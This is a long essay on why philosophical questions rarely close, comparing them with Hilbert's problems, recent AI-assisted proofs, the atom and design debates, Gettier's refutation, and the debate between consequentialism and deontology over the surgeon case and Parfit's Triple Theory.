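As a rough calculation, suppose Russell's book poses twelve separate questions, and each had the same chance of closing as one of Hilbert's, ten in 23. If the questions were independent, the chance that none would close is (13/23)¹², or about one in a thousand. So philosophy's questions clearly close less often than Hilbert's did. But if each had a one-in-ten chance of closing in a century, the chance that none would close is 0.9¹², or 28 percent. Russell's list is therefore compatible with philosophical questions closing slowly.

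Hilbert's questions were more precise on the whole, but his last problem asks for the further development of one branch of mathematics, and mathematicians usually regard it as too vague ever to count as solved. They had to make some of the other problems precise themselves. The tenth asks for a procedure that would decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Nobody in 1900 could have proved that there is no such procedure, because nobody had defined "procedure" exactly. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied definitions in 1936, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that the procedure Hilbert wanted does not exist. Church and Turing's work was close to philosophy, since they replaced an intuitive notion with an exact one, and nearly everyone accepted their definitions. Philosophers have also offered exact definitions of well-being, but none has won similar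 acceptance.

Hilbert's first problem shows what happens when mathematicians' shared premises don't settle a question. He asked whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen together showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the claim that there is no such set. Mathematicians still disagree about whether this counts as a solution or they should look for new axioms. In this respect, the first problem is much more like a philosophical problem than the others on Hilbert's list are.

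### Premise deniability

Proofs start from axioms that mathematicians accept, and experiments start from observations that scientists accept. Chalmers calls a premise a "consensus premise" if the community thinks it can't be denied, or can be denied only by giving up a great deal. An argument is "decisive" if it uses only consensus premises and equally uncontested inferences. Mathematicians and scientists have decisive arguments for strong and surprising conclusions, but philosophers have very few. An opponent can usually reject some premise of a philosophical argument without giving up much, which is called *premise deniability*.

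Russell's problem gives a clear example. In 1939 G. E. Moore offered a proof that external things exist by holding up his two hands. A sceptic can reply that Moore does not know he has hands, since he might be dreaming. Moore can answer that he is surer that he has hands than he is of any premise in the sceptic's argument. Each accepts that the other's argument is valid but rejects one of its premises because he rejects its conclusion. Philosophers sum this up by saying that one person's *modus ponens* (accepting the premises and drawing the conclusion) is another's *modus tollens* (rejecting the conclusion and so giving up a premise).

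Arguments usually lead philosophers to develop more refined versions of the rival views. For example, one objection to simple utilitarianism is that it would have a surgeon kill one patient to save several others with the organs. Some utilitarians accept this conclusion. Others adopt "two-level" utilitarianism, on which people should follow ordinary moral rules in daily life and calculate consequences only when they step back to reflect. The objection eliminates a crude version of the theory but leaves a better-defended one. Chalmers compares the surviving views to a fractal, a shape with fine detail at every scale, because philosophers remove many small regions of the space of possible views and almost never a large one.

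Scientists can also protect a theory by adjusting their background assumptions. However, Chalmers observes that they often reject the adjusted theory as untenable, whereas in philosophy such a theory usually remains respectable. New methods have not changed this. Philosophers now use formal logic, brain science and experiments on people's intuitions, but drawing a philosophical conclusion from the results requires a further premise, which is often as controversial as the conclusion.

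To find exceptions, Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly all philosophers think establish their conclusions. Most of the suggestions were arguments against specific theories. The few more positive ones included Descartes's argument for his own existence and the argument from evil for atheism. Descartes's argument hardly answers a big question, and support for atheism falls well short of near-universal agreement.

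Whether a premise is deniable depends on what a community tolerates, so the denials may or may not be reasonable. Chalmers thinks an argument with a deniable premise can still persuade people who have not taken sides. He reports that he and Andy Clark won over more people with their argument that objects such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind than he did with his arguments against physicalism, and he attributes this to people's weaker prior commitments on the first question. This would favour reflecting on new moral questions early, before people take sides, but people have already taken sides on most of the big moral questions.

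### Chalmers's seven explanations

Premise deniability describes the difference between philosophy and science without explaining it, so Chalmers considers seven proposals for a deeper explanation. The most popular is disciplinary speciation, a form of the selection effect in which answerable questions are moved out of philosophy into new sciences. He objects that this doesn't explain why the remaining questions proved harder.

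Chalmers thinks objective truth draws opinions together, so anti-realism would explain why philosophers fail to converge in some fields. But they disagree just as persistently in areas where anti-realism is implausible. Anti-realism also doesn't explain why they cannot agree on whether moral realism is true.

Some disagreements may be merely verbal, with each side using a key word in its own sense. Chalmers finds a good deal of this in debates about free will and language. But a real dispute often remains after both sides clarify their words, and he thinks it quite implausible that disagreement is merely verbal on many basic questions, including many about what people ought to do.

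He is harsher about the suggestion that philosophical claims are too remote from data. Claims about the distant past and the smallest particles are also remote from data, yet scientists still converge on them. Mathematicians could count their axioms and intuitions as data, but we would still need to explain why philosophers have no data of that kind, so he says the proposal comes close to relabelling the problem.

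Sociological explanations cite careers, loyalties and rewards. Chalmers's example is the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which was out of favour for decades partly because its leading critic, W. V. Quine, had so much influence over the profession and its graduate students. But scientists have loyalties too. Philosophy may reward dissent more or hold arguments to a higher standard, but Chalmers doubts that such differences could explain the gap between progress on the human genome project and progress on the mind–body problem.

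The two remaining proposals are that some psychological flaw prevents people from recognising philosophical truths, and that evolution never selected for philosophical ability. Chalmers thinks such a flaw must be part of the explanation if ideal reasoners would converge, but supporters of this proposal have to say what the flaw is and why it affects philosophical questions in particular. The evolutionary proposal has a further difficulty, because Hilbert's successors did very well at abstract mathematics, which evolution did not select for either.

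Chalmers thinks all seven explanations may be partly correct but are not enough even together, because none gives a good account of what is special about philosophical questions. He compares the questions to a lock, and human psychology and social organisation to a badly fitting key. If the difficulty comes from these human factors, AI systems might do better. He also considers whether the questions are hard for any mind, but sees no clear reason to expect this.

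### Philosophers' reluctance to rely on one another

Mathematicians can build on results they have never checked. After Alpöge's announcement, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". Philosophers rarely use one another's conclusions in this way. *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, by Lewis Ross of the London School of Economics (*Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, July 2026), examines the consequences.

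Ross points out that philosophers have organised their work like a science. They break a question such as what makes an act right into smaller ones, such as which goods make up a person's well-being and how to measure them, and spread these over thousands of specialised papers. Yet many philosophers think that nobody should settle a philosophical question by taking an expert's word for it. Someone wondering whether it is right to steal from the rich to give to the poor, for example, should not email a moral philosopher and adopt the reply. Ross worries that much of this effort is therefore predictably futile, because no one can read all the papers, and if no one takes them on trust either, the small answers will never combine into a large one.

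Ross agrees that deferring to an expert on the big questions would be arbitrary, since another expert would probably give a different answer, but he thinks deference is reasonable within a research programme whose members share assumptions and methods. A theorist who studies collective choice can trust a colleague's proof from axioms they both accept. Someone who judges policies purely by their effect on everyone's welfare can rely on a like-minded colleague's analysis of a medical treatment. Ross therefore credits progress to research communities rather than to philosophy as a whole, and he thinks some of them may already have answered big questions correctly. He argues that a community can know its answer is right even while rivals disagree, just as he knows the science he learned at school even though he might easily have gone to a school that taught creationism.

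This defence does more to show that philosophical knowledge is possible than to help outsiders find it. Ross accepts that most of the rival communities must be wrong and that any given philosopher probably belongs to one that is. AI assistants could read every paper and so remove the limit on how much one person can absorb, but trusting one community over another would be just as arbitrary. Cheap AI labour might only allow each community to complete its own theory.

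### What AI had closed in mathematics by late 2026

The Riemann proof is one of hundreds of solutions to long-standing open problems that, according to the Hindustan Times, people have found with AI since September 2026. Outsiders have been able to check some of these results much more thoroughly than others. The table lists the Riemann case and claims described in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. All but the first come from the AI company OpenAI.

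| Claim | Public material | Outside checks reported |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 17 million lines of Lean code | Several independent proof checkers accept it |
| Navier–Stokes problem: the equations of fluid flow can break down | 166-page paper and Lean code | Mathematicians believe the proof; the code and paper do not match |
| Cycle double cover conjecture: loops can cover each link of a suitable network exactly twice | Short paper | One specialist praised it; full check pending |
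| Kakeya conjecture, on turning a thin needle in a small space, holds in every dimension | The AI's output | Open to experts, no verdict yet |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast algorithms can be, is false | The AI's output | Open to experts, no verdict yet |
| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound | None; OpenAI is withholding 1,147 pages | A committee of five physicists is reviewing it |

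A machine-checked proof can still leave doubt about what the machine checked. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

At first, sceptics could say that AI was solving only the easier problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was good but could have been found in the 1980s. He expected AI to solve more problems that need only existing theory and a lot of patience, but guessed that these were a small proportion of the total. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't easily fit that description. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford noticed many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October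 proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but at first glance the full proof seemed different to him. AI still has limits even where answers are easy to check, and on 19 November Quanta Magazine described one in the race to find elliptic curves, a type of equation, with unusually many independent solutions.

These results weaken the inference that a question is unanswerable because it has been open for a long time, at least for questions with checkable answers. They give much less reason for optimism about moral questions, because Lean confirms only that a conclusion follows from its axioms. An AI system could usefully write out a moral argument in Lean and remove every error of reasoning, but an opponent could accept the whole derivation and reject a premise, as the sceptic does with Moore. People would also have to agree that the formal statement captured what they meant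 by "well-being" or "fairness". That kind of agreement was easy to reach for the Riemann hypothesis, but ethical disputes are often about what such terms mean.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as a source of understanding as well as certainty. So far the Riemann proof has provided only certainty. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told reporters he was "super excited" by it but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody fully understands it yet. Engineers and other mathematicians can still use the theorem because independent programs have checked the proof. If an AI system reached a moral conclusion by an argument too long for anyone to read, no such program could check whether its premises were true. People would have to either trust the system on the kind of question where philosophers do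 not trust one another, or wait for an argument they could follow.

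## Atoms, design and the definition of knowledge as questions that closed

In *The Value of Philosophy*, the last chapter of his 1912 book, Russell listed questions he expected to stay insoluble unless the human intellect became quite different. The first was whether the universe has "any unity of plan or purpose" or is "a fortuitous concourse of atoms". Philosophers had argued since ancient Greece about two questions that lie behind it: whether matter consists of atoms, and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. When Russell wrote, physicists had just closed the question about atoms, but biologists were still some way from closing the one about design.

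### Whether matter consists of atoms

In the fifth century BC, Leucippus and Democritus taught that everything consists of tiny, indivisible bodies moving through empty space. Aristotle replied that empty space is impossible and that matter can be divided without end. For more than two thousand years, each side could easily reject the other's premises, and nobody knew of an observation that would decide between them.

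In *A New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808), the English chemist John Dalton used atoms to explain the weights in which elements combine. In modern figures, 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen to make one gas and with 32 grams, exactly twice as much, to make another, as we would expect if each carbon atom takes either one oxygen atom or two. But chemists could use atoms to calculate these weights without believing that atoms existed, and around 1900 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach still did not believe in them.

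The decisive evidence came from specks floating in water. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown had seen through a microscope that such specks never stop jiggling. Albert Einstein worked out in 1905 how far they should drift if water consists of molecules that strike them unevenly from all sides. The average squared distance that a speck drifts along one direction in time t is

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN),

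where T is the temperature, η the water's viscosity, a the radius of the speck and R a constant already known from the study of gases. N is the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance, which for water is 18 grams. An experimenter can measure everything in the formula except N, so the drift reveals N. If water were continuous, N would in effect be infinite and the speck would stay still. Einstein predicted that a speck a thousandth of a millimetre across would drift about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute, which is far enough to see.

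From 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin and his students tracked such specks and found the predicted drift. Perrin also calculated N from how quickly grains in a liquid thin out with height, as air does up a mountain. In *Les Atomes* (1913) he compared about a dozen methods, including some based on the blue of the sky, on radioactivity and on the light from hot bodies. Their values for N ranged from roughly 6 to 7.5 × 10²³. Anyone who still denied that atoms exist had to explain why so many unrelated methods agreed on how many there were. Ostwald accepted atoms in 1909. Mach apparently held out until his death in 1916, when few other scientists still doubted them.

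Physicists confirmed that atoms exist but had to amend the ancient theory, which held that atoms were uncuttable. J. J. Thomson found the electron in 1897 and Ernest Rutherford found the atomic nucleus in 1911, so the things Perrin counted can be divided. Whether matter has any smallest parts is still unsettled. Philosophers also still debate questions that counting molecules cannot answer, such as whether particles arranged in the shape of a table make up a further thing, the table.

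### Whether living things need a designer

In *Natural Theology* (1802) the English clergyman William Paley argued that someone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker, and that we should infer a designer from the eye in the same way. David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) had already attacked this kind of argument. One of Hume's characters objects that organisms are not much like machines, and that the reasoning would support a committee of designers as well as a single one. But Hume had no good alternative explanation for why eyes are so well suited to seeing, so a believer could grant his points and still believe in a designer.

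Charles Darwin gave an explanation in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Members of a species vary, offspring inherit many of the variations, and more are born than can survive. Variations that help their bearers survive and breed therefore become more common, and over many generations small improvements can add up to an intricate organ. Darwin pointed to living animals whose eyes range from simple light-sensitive nerves to complex structures with lenses. He also collected evidence that species share ancestors. A human hand, a bat's wing and a porpoise's paddle contain the same bones in the same order, and island species resemble those of the nearest mainland even where the climates differ.

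Most biologists accepted common ancestry within about two decades, but many doubted that natural selection was powerful enough to do what Darwin claimed. One reason was that Darwin and most of his contemporaries thought offspring blend their parents' traits. If each child is the average of two randomly paired parents, the variance of a trait halves every generation. After ten generations less than a thousandth remains (1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024), leaving almost no variation for selection to act on. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, which biologists rediscovered in 1900, resolved this problem by indicating that parents pass on separate factors, now called genes, that do not blend. By the early 1930s R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright had worked out mathematically how selection acting on genes could produce large changes. DNA later provided an independent check on common ancestry.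 Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes and the other great apes have 24, which suggests that two ancestral chromosomes fused, and geneticists found the site of the fusion in human chromosome 2.

Biologists therefore took about seventy years after Darwin's book to close the question, and Russell was writing while they still disputed natural selection. Even now, a large minority of Americans reject human evolution, so the question is closed mainly among people who know the subject. A plan that needs the public to agree about values would likewise still have to persuade the public after the experts had agreed.

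Philosophers still debate the wider question of whether the universe has a designer. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers argues that scientific results generally leave the big philosophical questions open, and he counts evolution's bearing on theism among the few partial exceptions. He adds that modified versions of theism still have many serious adherents. Defenders of the design argument now often appeal to physics and ask why the constants of nature fall within the narrow range that seems to permit life.

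### Questions that leave philosophy

Russell gave an early and clear statement of the selection effect. He wrote that once definite knowledge of a subject becomes possible, people stop calling it philosophy and it becomes a separate science. His examples were astronomy, which had once been part of philosophy, Newton's great work on the principles of "natural philosophy", and psychology, which had only just separated. A teaching page from Lander University lists similar landmarks for other subjects, including books by Lavoisier (1789) and Dalton (1808) for chemistry and Comte's lectures of 1830–1842 for sociology. Russell concluded that philosophy's uncertainty is to a great extent "more apparent than real", but he called this only part of the truth, because he thought nobody could answer some of its questions.

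The selection effect can lead people to underrate philosophy's record or to overestimate how many questions will close next. As a toy example, suppose philosophers began with 25 easy questions, each with an even chance of closing in any century, and 25 hard ones, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance. After four centuries, about 24 hard questions and one or two easy ones would still be open. Someone who looked only at these 26 or so questions would see no successes and underrate the record. Only about one of them would be likely to close in the next century, because nearly all are hard, so someone who extrapolated from the first century, when a quarter of all the questions closed, would expect too much. Russell's point should therefore raise our estimate of philosophy's past success more than our estimate of its future success.

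Chalmers doubts that the effect explains as much as many philosophers suppose, because the new sciences often left the original big question unsettled. Psychologists have done little to settle how the mind relates to the body, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning, although logicians and physicists have come closer. He also tries to avoid the effect by starting the comparison in 1809 or 1909, after physics had left philosophy. Psychology, logic, linguistics and economics separated later, but he thinks they resolved too small a fraction of philosophy's big questions to bring its convergence near that of the hard sciences. Starting in 1809 still leaves at least one large success in the count, because a philosopher listing big questions that year, seven years after Paley's book, would very probably have included design in nature.

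Chalmers's other reply matters most for forecasting. He argues that the effect doesn't explain why the remaining questions proved harder. Some questions may have closed before others by luck, but he finds this implausible, so something about the remaining ones must make them hard to settle.

In 2013 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that the questions that left philosophy were generally those with checkable answers, where people can confirm a proposed solution by checking a proof or running an experiment. He therefore doubted that they belong in the same reference class as the philosophical problems that designers of advanced AI face. One critic answered that nobody can tell in advance which problems will prove easy, and gave the example that cognitive science would be even harder if the brain had turned out to be merely a conduit for the soul.

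The atom question gives each of them some support. It closed because people found a way to check the answer, as Dai's account predicts. But for over two thousand years they had no way to check it, until Einstein connected a quantity nobody could see to one that could be measured under a microscope. Philosophers have also been wrong about what is uncheckable. Comte said people could never know the chemical composition of the stars, and within about thirty years astronomers were determining it from starlight.

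However, the atomists and their opponents were both making claims about what the physical world contains, so a physical observation might clearly bear on them one day. Nobody has described, even in outline, an observation that would show whether consequences alone make an act right. The history of atoms is a reason not to assume that moral questions will always be impossible to check, but only a weak reason to expect a way to check them.

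### Gettier's refutation of a definition

Some questions seem to have closed without leaving philosophy. The standard example is whether knowledge is justified true belief. The definition requires justification because a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued in three pages that someone can have a justified true belief and still not know.

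He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, as when good evidence is misleading. He also assumed that if someone is justified in believing P, correctly deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then that person is justified in believing Q. One of his two cases runs as follows.

1. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket.
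2. Smith is therefore justified in believing that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket.
3. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. By the second assumption, he is justified in believing this too.
4. In fact Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket.

Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and he is justified in believing it. But he does not know it, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket, while the coins in his own pocket make it true.

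One case is enough to refute the definition, because a definition claims to cover every possible case. Establishing a replacement is much harder, because it would have to survive every case that anybody could invent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026), no replacement has won wide acceptance. One early repair was to rule out beliefs that rest on a false step, as Smith's did. But suppose that James sees a robot in a field that looks exactly like a dog, and a real dog is hidden just behind it. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true and justified, and he arguably didn't infer it from anything false, but he still seems to have been lucky rather than to know.

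Robert Nozick proposed another condition for knowledge, that the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false. This implies that someone who sees his hands knows he has them but doesn't know that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon, since such a victim would also believe he wasn't one. Most epistemologists reject the condition because they cannot accept that combination.

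Cases like Gettier's are much older than his paper. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks to the spot and happens to find water there under a rock. Russell later described someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. The refutation was available for nearly 1,200 years before it persuaded philosophers in general. This is modest evidence that AI assistants able to search the whole literature could help settle some questions sooner.

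It is less clear that the definition was ever an established view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a bit of a convenient fiction" that the definition was once widely accepted, because its twentieth-century attackers did most to formulate it. McGinn's *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?* describes it as the accepted theory before Gettier and still defends it despite the counterexamples. If the encyclopedia is right, philosophers did not overturn an ancient consensus, and the case is weaker evidence that they can close big questions.

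### How complete the agreement is

Chalmers and van Inwagen both say philosophers agree that this definition fails, and the encyclopedia reports that nearly all contemporary epistemologists accept that there are counterexamples. Philosophers as a whole agree less. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 1,025 people answered the question about the analysis of knowledge in 2020. Of these, 23.6 percent supported justified true belief, 32.2 percent preferred some other analysis, and 30.6 percent thought that knowledge has no analysis.

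About 62 percent chose exactly one of the two answers that reject the old definition. If everyone who gave an unlisted or combined answer also rejects it, the figure is 77 percent. So at most about three quarters of philosophers, rather than nearly all, accept the refutation they cite most often. Two randomly chosen respondents would agree on whether the old definition is correct between 44 and 64 percent of the time. Asked what kind of account is right, they would choose the same listed answer only about 25 percent of the time.

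Some of the dissent may be verbal. A philosopher who uses "justified" in a very demanding sense can say that Smith was never justified, and so keep the definition while agreeing that he doesn't know. The survey can't distinguish such people from those who think Smith does know. It also included many respondents who do not specialise in the theory of knowledge, and the question was one of sixty that not every respondent had to answer. But even on the most generous reading, the agreement is only that the definition fails. Those who reject it are almost evenly divided over whether knowledge has another definition.

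### Stoljar's optimism and Dietrich's pessimism

Daniel Stoljar defends a "reasonable optimism" about philosophical progress. In a short version of his case on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, he builds on his distinction between topics and questions. He argues that every field disagrees about its current questions, so the better test of progress is whether it has solved earlier ones, and he gives two examples.

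In 1960 W. V. Quine asked how words can have meanings, given that behaviour must determine what they mean but does not. If a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the speaker's behaviour does not settle whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Philosophers now agree, Stoljar says, that behaviour need not determine meaning, so Quine's question is solved. At about the same time, philosophers of history such as William Dray were asking how there can be causes in history, given that causes require strict laws and history has none. This question closed too, after Donald Davidson and others developed accounts of causation that link causes to laws less directly.

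In both examples philosophers began with claims that could not all be true, and solved the problem by giving one up. Gettier did something similar, whereas Perrin confirmed a positive account of matter. The table lists questions on which opinion has changed, a follow-up question for each, and the most popular answers to the follow-up in the 2020 PhilPeople results.

| Earlier question | Prevailing view now | Question that followed | Leading answers (percent) |
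|---|---|---|---|
| Does matter consist of atoms? | Yes | When do particles make up a larger object? | Sometimes 35.0; always 27.4 |
| Does the complexity of organisms require a designer? | No | Why do the constants of nature permit life? | No further explanation 32.1; they are not finely tuned 21.7 |
| Is knowledge justified true belief? | No | What is the right account of knowledge? | Another analysis 32.2; no analysis 30.6 |
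| How can words have meanings if behaviour must determine them and does not? | Behaviour need not determine them | What makes a thought be about something? | Causes or biological functions 34.7; interpretation 15.1 |
| How can history contain causes without strict laws? | Causes do not need them | What is causation? | Making a difference 37.2; a physical process or production 22.5 |

Stoljar is right that some questions within a topic can be solved even though the topic lasts, and that this can make the solutions easy to miss. But his claim that philosophy's pattern of success and failure resembles that of other fields fits these cases badly. After physicists established that atoms exist, they answered the next questions positively too, finding that atoms have nuclei, that nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, and that these consist of quarks. Each answer helped them find the next. In the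 table, no answer to a follow-up question has the support of even two in five respondents, although philosophers have worked on the question about knowledge for sixty years.

This difference matters for deferred reflection. People who must decide how to treat a new kind of being, for example, need an answer to the current question and would gain little from learning that an earlier version rested on a false assumption. Negative theses still have some practical value, because they can rule out particular mistakes before anyone acts on them.

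Eric Dietrich, whom Chalmers cites as a pessimist, takes the opposite view in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*. He claims that philosophy has not changed apart from a thin layer of modern logic and language, and that philosophers still struggle with the problems of the earliest Greek thinkers. The second claim is false, because those thinkers included Leucippus and Democritus, and their dispute with their opponents over atoms is over. Aristotle denied that atoms exist and explained the organs of animals by the purposes they serve. Today he would have to concede that atoms exist and accept a quite different account of organs.

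Dietrich could answer that Aristotle would learn all this from physicists and biologists, but which discipline gets the credit matters little for deferred reflection. A narrower version of Dietrich's claim is more plausible, namely that philosophers have never brought nearly everyone to agree on a positive answer to a big question by argument alone. Nothing in the table refutes it. Gettier, Quine's critics and Davidson mainly showed that philosophers could do without some assumption, and the two positive successes, on atoms and design, depended on measurement, fossils, breeding experiments and genetics.

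## The unresolved dispute between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics

Philosophers have had to answer the big question of what makes an act right by argument alone. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, no theory of right action was the sole choice of more than about a quarter of respondents.

*Consequentialists* hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. In the simplest version, act utilitarianism, the value of an act a is the total well-being it produces,

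V(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + u₃(a) + …,

where u₁ is the well-being of the first person, u₂ that of the second and so on. An act is right if no available alternative has a higher total. *Deontologists* hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce the higher total. *Virtue ethicists* begin with character. They ask which traits make someone a good person, such as honesty, courage and kindness, and judge acts by how such a person would behave.

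### From Aristotle to Sidgwick

Aristotle gave the classic account of virtue in the fourth century BC. He thought that people live well by exercising virtues, each of which lies between two faults, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. He offered no formula for the right act, because he thought finding it takes practical wisdom, which people gain from experience.

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant proposed testing an act by identifying the principle behind it and asking whether the agent could will that everyone follow that principle. *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2014) discusses his example of someone who wants to borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone made false promises whenever it suited them, nobody would believe a promise, so nobody could gain by making one. Kant's objection is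 that the principle defeats itself when everyone adopts it, whether or not the results would be bad.

Jeremy Bentham published his utilitarian theory in 1789 and proposed measuring pleasures and pains by features such as intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill revised the theory in 1861 to answer the complaint that it valued a pig's pleasures as highly as a poet's. He claimed that some pleasures are better in kind than others. *Five Girls on a Rock* (Gibbard, 2012) gives a case in which utilitarianism seems to conflict with duty. A widow's husband had been leading a secret life. A lie might spare her a great deal of misery, but it wrongs her if she really wants to know the truth.

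Henry Sidgwick tried to resolve such conflicts in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He examined three ways of deciding what to do: seeking one's own happiness (egoism), following the rules of common-sense morality (intuitionism), and seeking everyone's happiness (utilitarianism). He argued that the rules of common sense are too vague and conflict too often to be the final authority. The principles that still seemed self-evident to him after careful examination were very abstract, such as that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view. These principles led him to utilitarianism. In a review of *On What Matters* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mark Schroeder points out that this argument is demanding, because Sidgwick used only premises that he thought intuitionists were already committed to.

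Sidgwick could not do the same for egoism. Suppose a woman could give up 10 units of her own happiness to bring strangers 30. A utilitarian would tell her to do it and an egoist would tell her not to. Sidgwick thought the egoist was making no mistake, because people really are distinct from one another and it is reasonable for them to care especially about the only life they will live. The two principles would always agree if a God or some moral order made up for every sacrifice, but he could not show that one does. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason, and he ended his first edition by describing the search for a perfect ideal of rational conduct as doomed to "inevitable failure".

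Sidgwick's result should worry defenders of deferred reflection more than an ordinary disagreement does. In an ordinary disagreement, one side may have missed a fact or made a mistake that AI assistants could help find. Sidgwick, however, reasoned carefully and was certain of two principles that conflicted with each other. If his description is accurate, faster reasoning would only lead more people to the same conflict.

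### The surgeon and the rules

The debate over a surgeon who could kill one person to save several others shows how much the theories have changed since Sidgwick. In the usual version, five patients will die unless each receives an organ, and a healthy visitor is a match for all five. Killing him would save four more lives than sparing him.

Act utilitarians first replied that people would stop going to hospitals if surgeons killed visitors for their organs. Their critics then stipulated that nobody would ever find out. Some utilitarians accepted that the killing would then be right, arguing that our feelings about so strange a case are unreliable. Others moved to *rule consequentialism*, on which an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted it. A code that let surgeons kill visitors would leave everyone afraid of hospitals,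 so the best code forbids it, and the killing is wrong even if the surgeon could keep it secret.

In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to obey a rule even when everyone knows that breaking it would do more good. He objected that if good results justify the rules, there is no reason to obey one in such a case. The rule consequentialist could add an exception for secret killings that save lives on balance. But the same reasoning would justify an exception wherever breaking a rule would do more good, and the amended code would then recommend exactly what act utilitarianism does.

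Brad Hooker answered in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that people have to learn the rules, and a code with thousands of exceptions would be hard to teach and easy to abuse. The best code is therefore fairly simple. He also denied that rule consequentialists must start from the aim of producing the most good, and defended the theory because it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do. This answers the charge of rule worship, but deontologists began with the same convictions, such as that the surgeon must not kill, so they can fairly ask what the appeal to consequences adds.

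R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism keeps the aim of producing the most good, but holds that surgeons should train themselves never to consider killing a patient, because those who do will cause more harm than good over a career. Someone with perfect information might still judge a particular killing right. Bernard Williams objected that people cannot keep these two ways of thinking separate, since a person who sincerely thinks of killing as out of the question will find it hard to believe, on reflection, that the prohibition is only a useful habit. Williams also criticised the idea that a few people might know the true theory while everyone else follows the rules, which he compared to colonial government. Sidgwick had already accepted a similar idea, allowing that an act might be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly.

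In each round of this debate, someone improved their theory, but nobody was forced to abandon consequentialism. A consequentialist can now accept the killing, follow the best moral code or separate the two levels, and each position has defenders who know the objections to it.

The other two families developed in a similar way. Critics of Kant's test pointed out that its results depend on how the agent describes her principle. "Make false promises whenever it benefits me" fails, but a principle with enough special conditions might pass. In 1930 W. D. Ross gave up the single test and proposed a list of duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, which people have to weigh against each other. Virtue ethics was out of favour until 1958, when Elizabeth Anscombe argued that talk of moral obligation made little sense without a divine lawgiver. The same paper introduced the word "consequentialism"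 for a view she despised. Critics complained that virtue ethics didn't tell people what to do, and Rosalind Hursthouse replied that each virtue supplies a rule, such as "do what is honest". These rules can still conflict, as they do for the widow's friend, who has to choose between honesty and kindness.

### Parfit's attempt to unite three theories

In *On What Matters* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit tried to show that the dispute was much shallower than it looked. He compared Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. Contractualists, the best known of whom is T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected. Bares Partal reports that Parfit described his main topic as solving Sidgwick's dualism.

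Parfit called his conclusion the Triple Theory. As Kitcher (2012) sets it out in *The Supreme Principle*, an act is wrong if and only if it is forbidden by a principle that meets three conditions. The principle must be one of those that would make things go best as universal laws, one of the only ones that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, and one that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) defended the theory by arguing that Kant's test succeeds after two revisions and then supports rule consequentialism, and that Scanlon's formula also needs revising and would then support rule consequentialism too.

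In the revised version of Kant's test, the agent asks which principles everyone could rationally will everyone to accept, instead of whether she could will her own principle.

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
2. People can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Some principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose these.
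4. Nobody's personal reasons decisively outweigh those impartial reasons, so everyone could rationally choose the best principles.
5. For every significantly worse principle, somebody lacks sufficient reason to choose it.
6. The best principles are therefore the only ones that everyone could rationally choose, so everyone ought to follow them.

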